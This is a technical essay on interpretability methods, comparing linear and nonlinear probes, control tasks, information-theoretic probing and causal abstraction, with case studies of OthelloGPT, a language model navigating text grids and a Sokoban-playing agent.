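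If researchers can keep redefining a feature until a linear probe succeeds, no result will count against linearity. Lee and colleagues use the Othello case to show how much depends on the choice of feature, and they have the same worry about the weak linear representation hypothesis (LRH).

In the Othello case, however, the new variable passed tests that we wouldn't expect a merely convenient relabelling to pass. The same relabelling worked across the whole board. Some of the network's attention heads, which gather information from earlier moves, took it only from the current player's moves or only from the opponent's. Most importantly, Nanda and colleagues could edit the board by adding a single vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty" at each layer. When they changed a disc's owner this way, the network's predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the intervention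 based on the MLP probe and 2.72 for no intervention. The gap between the two methods was larger when they erased a disc, with 0.02 errors for the added vector and 0.11 for the MLP-based intervention.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network had a second linear copy of the board. Linear probes for each square at the end of layer 5 were 99.4% accurate. The researchers then removed the directions these probes used and trained new ones on what was left. Accuracy fell to 33%, the rate expected from random guessing among three answers. There is therefore only one small subspace for a linear probe to find for each square, and a probe trained on the wrong labels has no second linear copy to use. The experiment can't rule out a nonlinear copy, because the new probes were also linear.

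### A language model that walks to a goal square

Arghal and colleagues looked for something much closer to a goal. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, on grids drawn in text. Each drawing showed walls, open squares, the model's position and a goal square. They prompted the model to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. It reasoned in words and chose one move at a time from up, down, left and right. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and from empty rooms to mazes.

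The agent clearly behaved as if it had the goal. On 7-by-7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were on a shortest route, compared with 78.7% on 15-by-15 grids. Reflecting or rotating a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. But when there was no door and the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its inefficient moves took it towards the key.

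To find out whether the model represented the grid, the researchers took activations from the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model began to reason, and from the corresponding tokens after it had finished. Their probes had to say whether a given square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor, or lay outside the grid. They didn't train a separate probe for every square, as Nanda and colleagues had done for Othello. They trained one probe for all squares and told it which square to classify by joining the square's coordinates to the activation, so that the input was

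[activation, x, y].

The MLP probe, which had 1,024 hidden units, did best on 11-by-11 grids, where it classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for the linear probe. Arghal and colleagues took this difference as a sign that the model encodes its surroundings nonlinearly.

The MLP probe's maps were imprecise but useful. Depending on the size of the grid, the probe labelled the true goal square as "goal" 83–99% of the time and the agent's square as "agent" 72–100% of the time. It also gave these labels to several nearby squares, so many of its "goal" labels were wrong. On larger grids, the single most likely square was often slightly off, but even on the largest grids it was on average less than two steps from the right one, counting steps along rows and columns. Walls were harder for the probe to recover than the goal or the agent.

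Arghal and colleagues next checked whether the agent acted on these maps. They worked out the best moves on each decoded map and found that 82.5% of the agent's moves were among them. Of the moves that were mistakes on the true grid, an average of 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. They suggest that a substantial share of the agent's failures come from inaccurate beliefs about the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

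This is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weaker than the percentages suggest. Some mistakes will look optimal on a slightly wrong map by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four moves are often equally good. The opposite mismatch was also common. Depending on grid size, 61.1% to 86.6% of the moves that were mistakes on the decoded map were optimal on the true grid. If the maps showed what the agent believed, they should have predicted its moves better than the true grid did, but they did slightly worse at every grid size. When the researchers allowed several possible positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

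### What the linear probe couldn't draw

Someone who tried only the linear probe might have concluded that the agent had no map of the grid and didn't represent where its goal was. Arghal and colleagues avoided this by also training an MLP. But the linear probe's failure isn't good evidence for a nonlinear encoding either. They don't make this argument, but it relies only on their description of the probe.

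For each class c, such as "wall", the linear probe computes a score

s = u · h + px + qy + b,

where h is the activation, x and y are the coordinates of the square, and the weights u, p, q and b are different for each class. The probe chooses the class with the highest score. (This assumes that the normalisation before training only shifts and rescales each input.)

The term u · h is the same for every square in a grid, so the activation can make "wall" more likely everywhere but not more likely in one square than in another. Only px + qy changes from square to square, and it changes in the same way for every grid.

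If three neighbouring squares in a row are wall, open and wall, the probe can't classify all three correctly. Let D be the score for "wall" minus the score for "open". D changes by the same amount with each step, so its value in the middle is the average of its values at the two ends. If D is positive at both ends, it must also be positive in the middle, so the probe prefers "wall" there too.

More generally, the squares that the probe assigns to a class always form a *convex* region, meaning that if two squares belong to the region, so does every square on the straight line between them. The region's edges are straight, and changing the activation can shift them but not rotate them, because their directions depend only on p and q.

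The probe can only assign each type of square to a convex region, and real grids aren't laid out that way. It can't represent scattered walls. It also can't represent the wall around the outside of a grid, because a convex region containing all four corners contains the whole grid. It can't even represent a goal in the middle of an empty room, because a convex region containing the open floor on both sides of the goal also contains the goal.

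This probe would fail however the model encoded the grid. Even if the activation had one unit for every square, equal to 1 for a wall and 0 otherwise, so that the map was encoded as linearly as possible, the probe couldn't reproduce the map. It would also fail on OthelloGPT, where the board is linearly readable with over 99% accuracy. At the start of an Othello game, two black and two white discs fill the four central squares, with matching colours diagonally opposite. The line between the black discs crosses the line between the white ones, so the two colours can't lie in separate convex regions.

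For a map with scattered walls, the probability that this probe finds a linear encoding (d in the earlier calculation) is zero. A researcher who starts at even odds therefore stays at even odds after the probe fails, whatever she thinks about the other premises.

The MLP doesn't have this limitation because it can combine the coordinates with the activation in nonlinear ways. This gives it an advantage unrelated to how the model encodes the map. For example, the outer wall is in the same place in every grid of a given size, and it makes up 40 of the 121 squares in an 11-by-11 grid. Given the grid size, an MLP can label all 40 from their coordinates alone. Some of the gap between 39.1% and 75.7% may therefore come from squares the MLP can label this way.

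### A linear probe that could have drawn it

The simplest way to test whether the map is linearly readable is to train a separate linear probe for each square, as Nanda and colleagues did for Othello. The score for "wall" at a square would then be a weighted sum of the activation's components, with weights specific to that square. The direction for a wall at (3, 4) could be unrelated to the direction for a wall at (3, 5), so the probes could recover any pattern of walls that the activation encoded linearly.

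For an 11-by-11 grid with five classes and activations of 2,880 numbers, these probes would have about 1.7 million weights. The original linear probe had about 14,000 and the MLP had about 3 million, so size is no reason to prefer the MLP. The main difficulty is that the goal is on any one square in only a small fraction of grids, so each probe would have few examples of the goal there to learn from.

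A probe can share what it learns between squares if it multiplies the activation by a representation of the square. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe of this kind for OthelloGPT. It first turns the activation h into a matrix B(h) by weighted sums, and then computes

score = rᵀ B(h) f,

where r is a learned vector for the square and f is a learned vector for "mine", "yours" or "empty". For any given square and label, r and f are fixed, so the score is still a weighted sum of the activation. The probe therefore remains a fair test of linearity, unlike an MLP.

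A probe with one vector for each square reached 99% accuracy with about 57,000 weights, compared with about 98,000 for separate linear probes. The researchers could recover the separate probes' directions almost exactly from its weights if it had enough dimensions. Another version uses a vector for each row and each column instead, which would suit the grid world well.

The probe has to learn the vectors for squares, rows or columns. Multiplying the activation by the raw coordinates x and y isn't enough, because for any given activation the score would still rise or fall steadily across the grid. The edges of the regions could then lie at different angles on different grids, but the regions would still be convex.

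If a probe of this kind matched the MLP, the linear probe's failure would have been an artefact of its inputs. If it did much worse even with enough data, the case for nonlinear encoding would be much stronger. Anyone can run this test, since Arghal and colleagues have published their activations and trained probes.

The Othello case suggests probing for the goal's position relative to the agent, as well as its position on the map, before concluding that the model encodes the goal nonlinearly. The model might represent the goal as three squares right and two up from the agent, as the taxi network represents the bearing of its destination. The goal's square on the map would then depend on the agent's position as well, so a probe for "goal at (7, 5)" could fail while a probe for "goal three squares to the right" succeeded.

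### How far is the goal?

The same study contains a comparison in which the linear probe did about as well as the MLP. Arghal and colleagues trained both kinds of probe to predict the number of steps on the shortest route from the agent to the goal. This is a single number for each grid, so the probe doesn't need to know which square the researcher is asking about. The results were:

| Probe | R², before reasoning | R², after reasoning | Average error, before | Average error, after |
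|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.42 | 0.47 | 3.40 steps | 3.13 steps |
| MLP | 0.40 | 0.36 | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |

R² is the share of the variation in distance that the probe accounts for. The linear probe had the higher R², but the MLP had the smaller average error. Both can be true because R² depends on squared errors, so a few very bad predictions lower it a lot. The MLP was probably closer on most grids and further off on a few.

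Neither probe was very accurate, and both may have relied partly on grid size, since larger grids tend to have longer routes. Still, the activations came from the same model doing the same task, and the large gap between the probes on the map did not appear here. We would expect this if the gap came mostly from how the researchers gave the map probe its coordinates. It doesn't prove that explanation, because a model could encode distance linearly and wall positions nonlinearly.

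The best time to probe also depends on the variable. The map's accuracy fell from 75% before reasoning to 60% after it, but the model's next move became easier to predict. A small transformer trained on the activations predicted that move correctly 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% after, compared with 25% for guessing. A researcher who probed only after reasoning would have been less likely to find the goal's location.

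### Trying to change the agent's mind

To test whether the agent uses the information the probes read, Arghal and colleagues tried *activation patching*. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and had no good move in common. They then copied activations from the model's run on one grid into its run on the other. If the copied activations determined the agent's choice, it should have switched to a move that suited the grid they came from.

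The researchers copied activations at the tokens for the whole grid, at the tokens for the changed squares only, and at the points just before and just after the reasoning. Copying a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the model's move in 456 runs. Copying every layer at once did change it, but according to the paper's main text, only at the grid tokens or at the token immediately before the answer. In a control where both grids required the same move, copying activations left the move unchanged in all 144 runs, so the procedure wasn't simply disrupting the model.

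Patching replaces the whole activation, so it transfers both linearly and nonlinearly encoded information. A nonlinear encoding therefore can't explain the 456 failures, and these results aren't evidence for or against linearity.

More likely, the model had other sources for the same information. A transformer can look back at earlier tokens, so replacing one layer's activations at the end of the prompt leaves the original drawing of the grid available. After the reasoning, the model can also read its own text, which may already state the move. OthelloGPT was similarly hard to edit at a single layer. In an example from Li and colleagues, the network restored a flipped disc at the next layer, and their best results came from editing five layers in a row. Nanda and colleagues also had to edit enough layers before the predicted moves changed.

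The successful patches also show little about how the model uses its map. Copying every layer at the grid tokens is almost the same as giving the model the other grid. Copying every layer at the token just before the answer replaces the final activation, from which the model calculates the answer. In both cases, the move would change even if the model never used the map that the MLP decoded at the end of the prompt.

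The Othello experiments suggest a more informative intervention. If a researcher first found a working linear probe for a given square, she could take its direction for "goal at this square", add it at many layers while subtracting the direction for the true goal, and see whether the agent heads for the new square.

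## What nonlinear probes can and cannot settle

A nonlinear probe can succeed where a linear one fails, but the more a probe can compute, the harder it is to tell whether the network worked out the answer or the probe did. For example, the MLP that recovered disc colours from OthelloGPT may have worked them out by combining whether each disc belonged to the player to move with whose turn it was.

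### Testing a probe on random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For comparison, they devised a *control task* by randomly assigning each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags, which it kept in every sentence. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only get them right by memorising each word's tag.

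A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. On ELMo's first layer, the results were:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP beat the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so its small advantage on the real task may have come from memorising more. Shrinking the MLP to ten hidden units barely reduced its accuracy on the real tags and made it much more selective. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably improve selectivity. Linear probes can also memorise a great deal, as the linear probe scored 71.2% on the random tags.

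Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can change which one looks best. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that each word's identity is easier to read in the first layer, which would help a probe predict both the real tags and the random control tags.

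A control task works only if it matches a shortcut the probe could take. Random tags work for words because most words in the test sentences also appear in the training sentences. If every maze appeared only once, no probe could predict random labels for new mazes, and selectivity would equal accuracy minus chance. Barez and colleagues leave out this condition when they describe a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs.

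*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for a different shortcut. Its probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will produce a correct answer when the researchers patch them into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising an activation's position. One control gives all the activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 main probes beat the second control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another. On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The equivalent of the first control for the grid-world MLP probe would be to give each square a fixed random label, since that probe's shortcut was the square's coordinates.

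### What selectivity leaves open

A selective probe may still be computing the property itself rather than reading it from the network. Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020), in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*, trained a small MLP to identify the next word, from a vocabulary of 8,282, using the activation for the current word. ("Linear" in their title refers to the order of words in a sentence.) At layer 3 of BERT, a language model from Google, the probe was right 62.3% of the time, compared with at most 12% before the model had added any context. A probe could therefore work out a word's grammatical role from its neighbours, even if the model had stored only the neighbours. A control task wouldn't reveal this, because knowing the neighbours doesn't help with random tags. Barez and colleagues go too far when they take high selectivity to show that a representation itself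 encodes the property.

Low selectivity is hard to interpret too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tests a method of probing a language model by prompting it, which got 74.48% of random tags right. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that random tags can't be in the representation. If an activation identifies the word, it also determines the word's random tag, so a high score on random tags partly reflects the representation.

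### No more information than the input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that researchers should stop looking for weaker probes and use the best-performing one they can find. They treat probing as a way to estimate *mutual information*, the amount that an activation R reveals about a variable T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

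H(T) is the uncertainty about T before anyone sees the activation, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If the cheese is equally often on the left and the right, H(T) is one bit. An activation that determines the side with certainty carries one bit of information about it, and one that justifies only 90% confidence carries about 0.53 bits.

A probe can't extract information that a representation doesn't contain, so its performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information between the representation and the property being probed. The best probe gives the tightest bound. On this view, finding structure in a representation is the same as learning the task from it. Pimentel and colleagues also question penalising a probe for memorising, since memorising words is a large part of knowing a language.

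Their argument has an awkward consequence for probing. By a theorem called the *data-processing inequality*, processing data can't add information about anything. A network computes its activations from an input S, so

I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

If different inputs always produce different activations, one could in principle recover the input from its activation, so no information is lost and the two sides are equal. Pimentel and colleagues think this assumption is mild because there are far more possible vectors than possible sentences, so two sentences are very unlikely to produce exactly the same vector.

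Suppose a neural network controls a mouse in a maze. Its input is a picture of the maze, and no two pictures produce the same activations at any layer. The picture shows where the cheese is, so every layer contains that information, whether the network steers towards the cheese, ignores it or has random weights. A perfect probe would find the cheese's location in all three cases, so its success is no evidence that the network steers towards the cheese.

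Mutual information is equally useless for detecting a goal that the network has on every input. Because the goal never varies, the activation cannot reduce uncertainty about it, so the mutual information is zero even if one unit is devoted to representing the goal.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers who prefer simple probes really care about *ease of extraction*, meaning how easily the rest of the network could use the information. They also conclude that nobody had defined this rigorously. Counting a probe's layers isn't enough to define it, since an MLP with one hidden layer can approximate almost any function if the layer is large enough.

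### Matching any network to any algorithm

Interventions are meant to test whether the network uses the information, but *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that they have the same problem as nonlinear probes when they rely on a powerful enough nonlinear function.

*Causal abstraction* is a method that compares a network with a simpler algorithm. If changing part of the network always has the same effect as changing a variable in the algorithm, the network counts as implementing the algorithm. To find the right part, a researcher uses an *alignment map*, an invertible function that converts an activation into new coordinates and reserves some of them for the variable. She replaces the reserved coordinates with those from a run on another input, converts the result back into an activation, and lets the network finish its run. In distributed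 alignment search, the method that Csordás and colleagues adapted for their recurrent networks, the map is a rotation and therefore linear.

Sutter and colleagues proved that if any invertible map is allowed, there is always one that matches the network perfectly to any algorithm for its task. The proof requires five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
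- At every layer, each possible output is the clear winner for at least one activation.
- The network is big enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a unit of its own, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works by building a lookup table into the map. Suppose the map converts each of the mouse's activations into two coordinates, and each coordinate alone is enough to identify the maze. Maze 17 becomes (17, 17) and maze 42 becomes (42, 42). Copying the first coordinate from maze 17 into the run on maze 42 gives (17, 42), a combination that no maze produces. The map can therefore convert (17, 42) back into any activation not already in use, including one that makes the mouse turn whichever way the algorithm requires. This works even for an absurd algorithm, as long as it gives the right answers without interventions.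 A rotation can't be chosen this freely, because how it maps ordinary activations largely determines how it maps combinations of them.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares Sutter and colleagues' theorem to an old argument in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if almost any mapping between physical and computational states is allowed. Philosophers responded by adding requirements about causes and about what would happen under other circumstances. Causal abstraction includes such requirements, but the theorem shows that they aren't enough.

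### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to train such maps and measured how often the network gave the algorithm's answer after an intervention.

In the first task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to detect whether the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The natural algorithm checks whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. With rotations, which are linear maps, a trained network matched this algorithm much less well at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggested that the algorithm's variables were no longer linearly encoded there. With a nonlinear map, the match was nearly perfect at every layer. But the most complex nonlinear map also produced a match of over 80% on a network with random weights, where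 guessing would give about 50%.

The second task used language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The model reads about two people, such as Juana and Kristi, who find a mango. If Kristi then gives it to someone, the model should answer "Juana". The algorithm checks whether the giver is the person named first or second and picks the other one. Nonlinear maps matched this algorithm to untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. They could also match it to the two smallest models after training, although those models never learned the task. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it almost perfectly throughout training. Rotations did so only once it was fully trained.

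The untrained networks don't solve the task, so they don't meet the theorem's last condition, and the theorem doesn't explain these results. The experiments are more worrying than the theorem for researchers who use such maps, because the maps must have supplied a solution that the networks didn't have.

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *nonlinear representation dilemma*. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss what a network encodes nonlinearly, but without any restriction on the maps, she can match the network to any algorithm. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose a restriction between these extremes.

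### Linearity as a claim and as a restriction

The claim that a network's encoding is linear is empirical, and the onion networks show that it can be false. Using only linear probes is a choice of method, which may or may not be useful. Even if the encoding is nonlinear, researchers still need some restriction on their probes, because without one even an untrained network can pass the test. But a good reason for using only linear probes doesn't make the encoding linear.

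When a linear probe fails to find a goal, a researcher can conclude that the network doesn't represent the goal only if she assumes that it would be linearly encoded. When a probe succeeds, she needs it to have been linear so that she can be confident it read the goal from the network rather than computing it itself. This reason for using linear probes gives her no reason to think that a goal would be linearly encoded.

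*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) requires linear maps in its definition of a representation. This may be convenient, but it means that a network that encodes a variable nonlinearly doesn't count as representing it at all. Geiger and colleagues report that nobody has found a pretrained large language model that uses a nonlinearly encoded causal variable. But they also list more than a dozen studies of language models and other networks that assume any causal variable can be found with linear maps, and a search limited to linear maps could hardly have found a counterexample.

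Linearity may not be the best restriction. Geiger and colleagues note that some neuroscientists consider arbitrary linear maps too permissive and others too restrictive. Interventions using Sutter and colleagues' rotations sometimes produced the right answer more often than the network did without intervention, so even a linear map may partly learn the task.

### Restrictions that allow some nonlinearity

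One option is to allow only the nonlinear steps that a hypothesis about the network's mechanism calls for. If the next layer of the mouse's network can check whether two signs agree, a probe that makes the same check reads the activation much as the network does. The onion intervention, which learns a scale for each position, is restricted in a similar way. Sutter and colleagues cite another example from White and colleagues (2021), whose nonlinear probe recovered grammatical structure better than a linear probe with the same number of parameters. Extra parameters can't explain that advantage, but two probes of the same size can still differ in what they can compute.

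Another option is to charge the probe for its complexity. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures how many bits it would take to send someone the labels if they already had the activations. The total includes the cost of describing the probe and the cost of correcting its mistakes. Suppose there are 10,000 mazes, so that sending the side of the cheese for each one takes 10,000 bits. With invented but simple costs, the comparison might be:

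| Probe | Describing the probe | Correcting mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 500 bits | 3,000 bits | 3,500 bits |
| MLP | 4,000 bits | 200 bits | 4,200 bits |

The linear probe needs fewer bits in total, even though it makes more mistakes. With 100,000 mazes and the same error rates, correcting mistakes would take ten times as many bits, and the MLP would need 6,000 bits in total compared with 30,500 for the linear probe. The penalty makes the trade-off explicit, but which probe is better still depends on the amount of data. Kunz and Kuhlmann also point out that nobody has proved which probes are too weak to learn a given task by themselves, so any limit on a probe's power is partly arbitrary.

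Testing on new inputs gives a better reason to trust a nonlinear map if the inputs are new in the right way. In Sutter and colleagues' main experiment with the Pythia models, the test sentences were new but the names in them weren't. When the researchers used names that hadn't appeared in training, even complex maps failed on the untrained model. On the trained model, the nonlinear map still matched perfectly and the rotation did reasonably well. Testing on new names therefore distinguished the model that had learned the task from the one that hadn't, which testing on new sentences alone had failed to do.

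Geiger and colleagues' reply centres on generalisation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense even if the map between them is bizarre, because the map lets someone control the network. But they want an explanation that also predicts what the network will do in new situations, and a map foreign to how the network works is unlikely to provide one. They also write that the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments couldn't be learned. This is true of one algorithm for the four-vector task, but Sutter and colleagues did learn maps for the others, and those maps worked on new test examples. Exposing a bad map therefore takes a more demanding test than new examples of the same kind.

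Interventions are useful alongside such restrictions but can't replace them, since Sutter and colleagues' misleading scores all came from interventions. When a nonlinear map converts edited coordinates back into an activation, it can write the desired answer into that activation. Running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network would help catch this. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) also points out that agreement under interventions, even when perfect, doesn't by itself show where in the network each variable is represented.

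### When a nonlinear probe finds nothing

A nonlinear probe's failure to find a variable is not strong evidence that the variable is absent. Even if a powerful enough probe could find the variable in almost any network, no real probe is that powerful. Sutter and colleagues found a clear case of a probe missing information that was there. One of their algorithms for the four-vector task keeps a copy of the first vector. Their nonlinear map matched it only about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Yet when they ran 1,280,000 inputs through the network, every input produced a different activation, so the first vector was almost certainly recoverable in principle.

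The map matched the algorithm on more than 99% of its training data when trained on 1,000 examples, presumably by memorising them, but never got above 55%, even on its training data, when trained on 1,280,000. The researchers think the map was too small to represent the complicated function the theorem calls for. In one of five separately trained copies of a Pythia model, they found no match even though the model had learned the task, and they suspect they had trained the map badly.

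Pimentel and colleagues ran into a similar problem with deep MLP probes, although they trained 50 for each estimate and kept the best. They compared BERT's activations with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector regardless of context. In theory, BERT's activations contain at least as much information about parts of speech, because they also identify the word. But in Turkish the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText, and BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. The researchers attribute this to limited training data.

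A null result from a nonlinear probe rules out only the encodings that this kind of probe could have learned from its training data. That is more than a linear probe's null result rules out, but concluding that the information is absent still requires assumptions about how it would be encoded and what the probe can learn.

A failed nonlinear probe may be only slightly stronger evidence against a goal than a failed linear one. In the earlier calculation, which assumed a 50% chance that the encoding was linear, a failed linear probe reduced the probability of the goal from 50% to about 37%. Suppose an MLP can represent 90% of the likely encodings but, because it is harder to train, finds them only 60% of the time. Its failure would reduce the probability from 50% to about 34%.

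That calculation also assumed that the probe never succeeds unless the network has the goal. This is less plausible for an MLP, which might work out the location of a target from information the network doesn't use. If f is the probability of such a success, and r, l and d are the three probabilities as before (with l now covering every encoding the probe could represent), then

P(G | failure) = (1 − rld) / (2 − rld − f).

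If f is 0.3, the MLP's failure leaves the probability of the goal at about 42%, so it is weaker evidence against the goal than the linear probe's failure. If f is 0.49, the MLP is about as likely to succeed without the goal as with it, so its failure is not evidence either way.

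## How far linearity can be presumed

A researcher usually can't test the linearity premise on the goal itself, so she has to rely on general reasons for expecting linear encodings. Networks can use such encodings with little computation, training seems to favour them, and linear methods have often worked. The flexibility of nonlinear probes isn't a good reason to expect linear encodings, because it affects which probes to trust and not how networks encode things.

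### Cheap to read

Most layers of a network begin by taking weighted sums of the activations they receive. If one unit encodes which side the cheese is on, a unit in the next layer can use that information with a single weight. If the side depends on whether two signs agree, the next layer needs two extra units to compute it. When many later parts of the network use the side, the network could compute it once and pass it on in linear form, which would avoid repeating the work in each part. A linear probe would then fail at the early layer and succeed at a later one, which is a good reason to probe several layers.

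But two extra units add little computation, and nonlinear steps follow the weighted sums anyway. Lee and colleagues call the idea that networks tend to retrieve information in ways that take little computation "largely speculative". Other constraints can favor nonlinear representations, as in the small recurrent networks that seem to have saved space by storing lists as onions.

Later layers can read a linear representation with little computation. This is a reason to expect linearity only in the variables those layers use, and the goal may not be one of them. Suppose an early layer combines the cheese's location with the mouse's liking for cheese and passes on only "turn left". The later layers then don't use the goal, so this argument gives no reason to expect them to represent it in any form.

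### What training favours

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, tried to derive linear structure from how language models learn. In their theory, a text settles some yes-or-no concepts about the next word and leaves others open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal, but not whether it is male or female. As in Park and colleagues' framework, the model scores each word y by multiplying the final activation h(x) by a vector u(y).

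They first consider texts that leave gender open. Suppose the model gives the same odds of female to male in all of them, whichever pair of words it is choosing between. Then

h(x) · (u(queen) − u(king)) = h(x) · (u(woman) − u(man))

for every such text x. The two differences must therefore be identical, at least within the part of the space that these activations span. The condition holds when concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues admit that it is too strict for language in general.

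Their main result doesn't need this condition. Let h_F be the activation for a text that settles that the next word is female, and h_M the activation for one that settles that it is male. Training pushes the probability of "king" towards zero after the first text, and the probability of "queen" towards zero after the second. If v = u(queen) − u(king), this part of the training problem amounts to minimising

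exp(−h_F · v) + exp(h_M · v).

The sum shrinks as v grows longer in a direction that separates h_F from h_M. Gradient descent, the standard training method, makes v converge to the direction that separates them by the widest margin. The difference between the word vectors for "woman" and "man" is trained on the same two activations with the same sum, so it converges to the same direction. A single direction for gender therefore emerges even though the training objective has no term for one. A further result suggests that when the model learns its activations and word vectors together, the two tend to align.

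These results depend on strong assumptions:

- Every concept is either present or absent.
- Each combination of concepts has its own word, so the next word reveals all of them.
- Every combination of concepts occurs in training, as does every way of settling some and leaving others open.
- The model can give each context any vector it likes, whereas a real network has to compute the vector through many layers.
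- The proof about gradient descent covers a simplified part of training, with the activations held fixed.

The theory, like Park and colleagues' guarantee, applies only to the final layer. But in Lee and colleagues' survey, nonlinear representations appeared most often in that layer, and the clearest linear structure tends to be in the middle layers.

Goals fit this theory poorly too, because a single word seldom reveals them. The theory might still cover a goal that reliably shifts the odds between particular words, but it doesn't cover agents that learn from rewards instead of predicting text.

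### A plan that linear probes could read

An agent that learned from rewards provides some of the best evidence that linear probes can find goal-related variables. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* examines a network that plays Sokoban on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes and four targets. The agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network had no built-in planning algorithm or model of the game, but after training it solved 97.3% of new levels.

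The researchers guessed that the agent would plan in terms of individual squares. For each square, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the agent would step onto it again and, if so, from which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would push a box off the square, and which way. Each probe had five possible outputs: "up", "down", "left", "right" and "never". Its input was the 32 units for that square in one layer, so it had only 160 weights.

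For comparison, the researchers trained probes on the raw contents of the board. They also tried larger probes that read a 3-by-3 patch around each square. Most squares belong to "never", so a probe could be accurate overall while missing every planned move. The researchers therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of a probe's "up" labels that are right with the share of true "up" squares that it finds. A perfect score is 1. Averaged over the five answers, the scores were:

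| What the probe reads | Agent's moves | Box pushes |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for one square | 0.80–0.86 | 0.87–0.93 |
| Raw contents of one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Activations for a 3-by-3 patch | 0.88–0.90 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Raw contents of a 3-by-3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. The raw contents of one square are an easy baseline to beat, because they reveal nothing about the rest of the board. The comparison shows that the network has brought information from elsewhere to that square and used it to predict the future, but not that the agent acts on the prediction.

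To test that, the researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short path, and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved 90–99% of the levels by the long path. In another 200 levels, similar changes made it push a box the long way round 56–81% of the time. With random vectors of about the same size, the success rates were 28–34% in the first set and 4–32% in the second, and they varied widely between vectors.

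A test that improved the agent's performance is more telling, because making an agent perform worse is easier. The agent failed all 200 levels in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor, unless it had extra time before moving. Adding the vectors for a better plan let it solve levels of this kind without the extra time, although the effect depended on the layer. The probes also decoded more accurate plans when the agent had extra time, as one would expect if it were using that time to plan.

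The study also used linear probes to test whether the agent plans by listing its actions in order, such as "left, left, up, right". The researchers trained the probes on a layer's entire state to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes trained on the raw board, and the researchers concluded that they had falsified the hypothesis.

That conclusion requires the linearity premise, which is more plausible here than usual because the same network encodes a different kind of plan linearly. But the network also contains a good deal of information about its future actions in a form that linear probes can't read. A program that started at the agent's square and followed the decoded directions could often work out the next few moves, though the researchers note that it is usually unclear which planned path the agent will follow. A researcher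 who had probed only for lists of actions might have concluded that the agent didn't plan at all.

The probes' success may not carry over to other networks. This network has separate units for every square and processes all squares in the same way, which makes a simple code for each square natural. A language model has no such layout. In addition, the probes decode a plan rather than a goal. The agent's goal of getting boxes onto targets is the same in every level, so there is no variation for a probe to detect.

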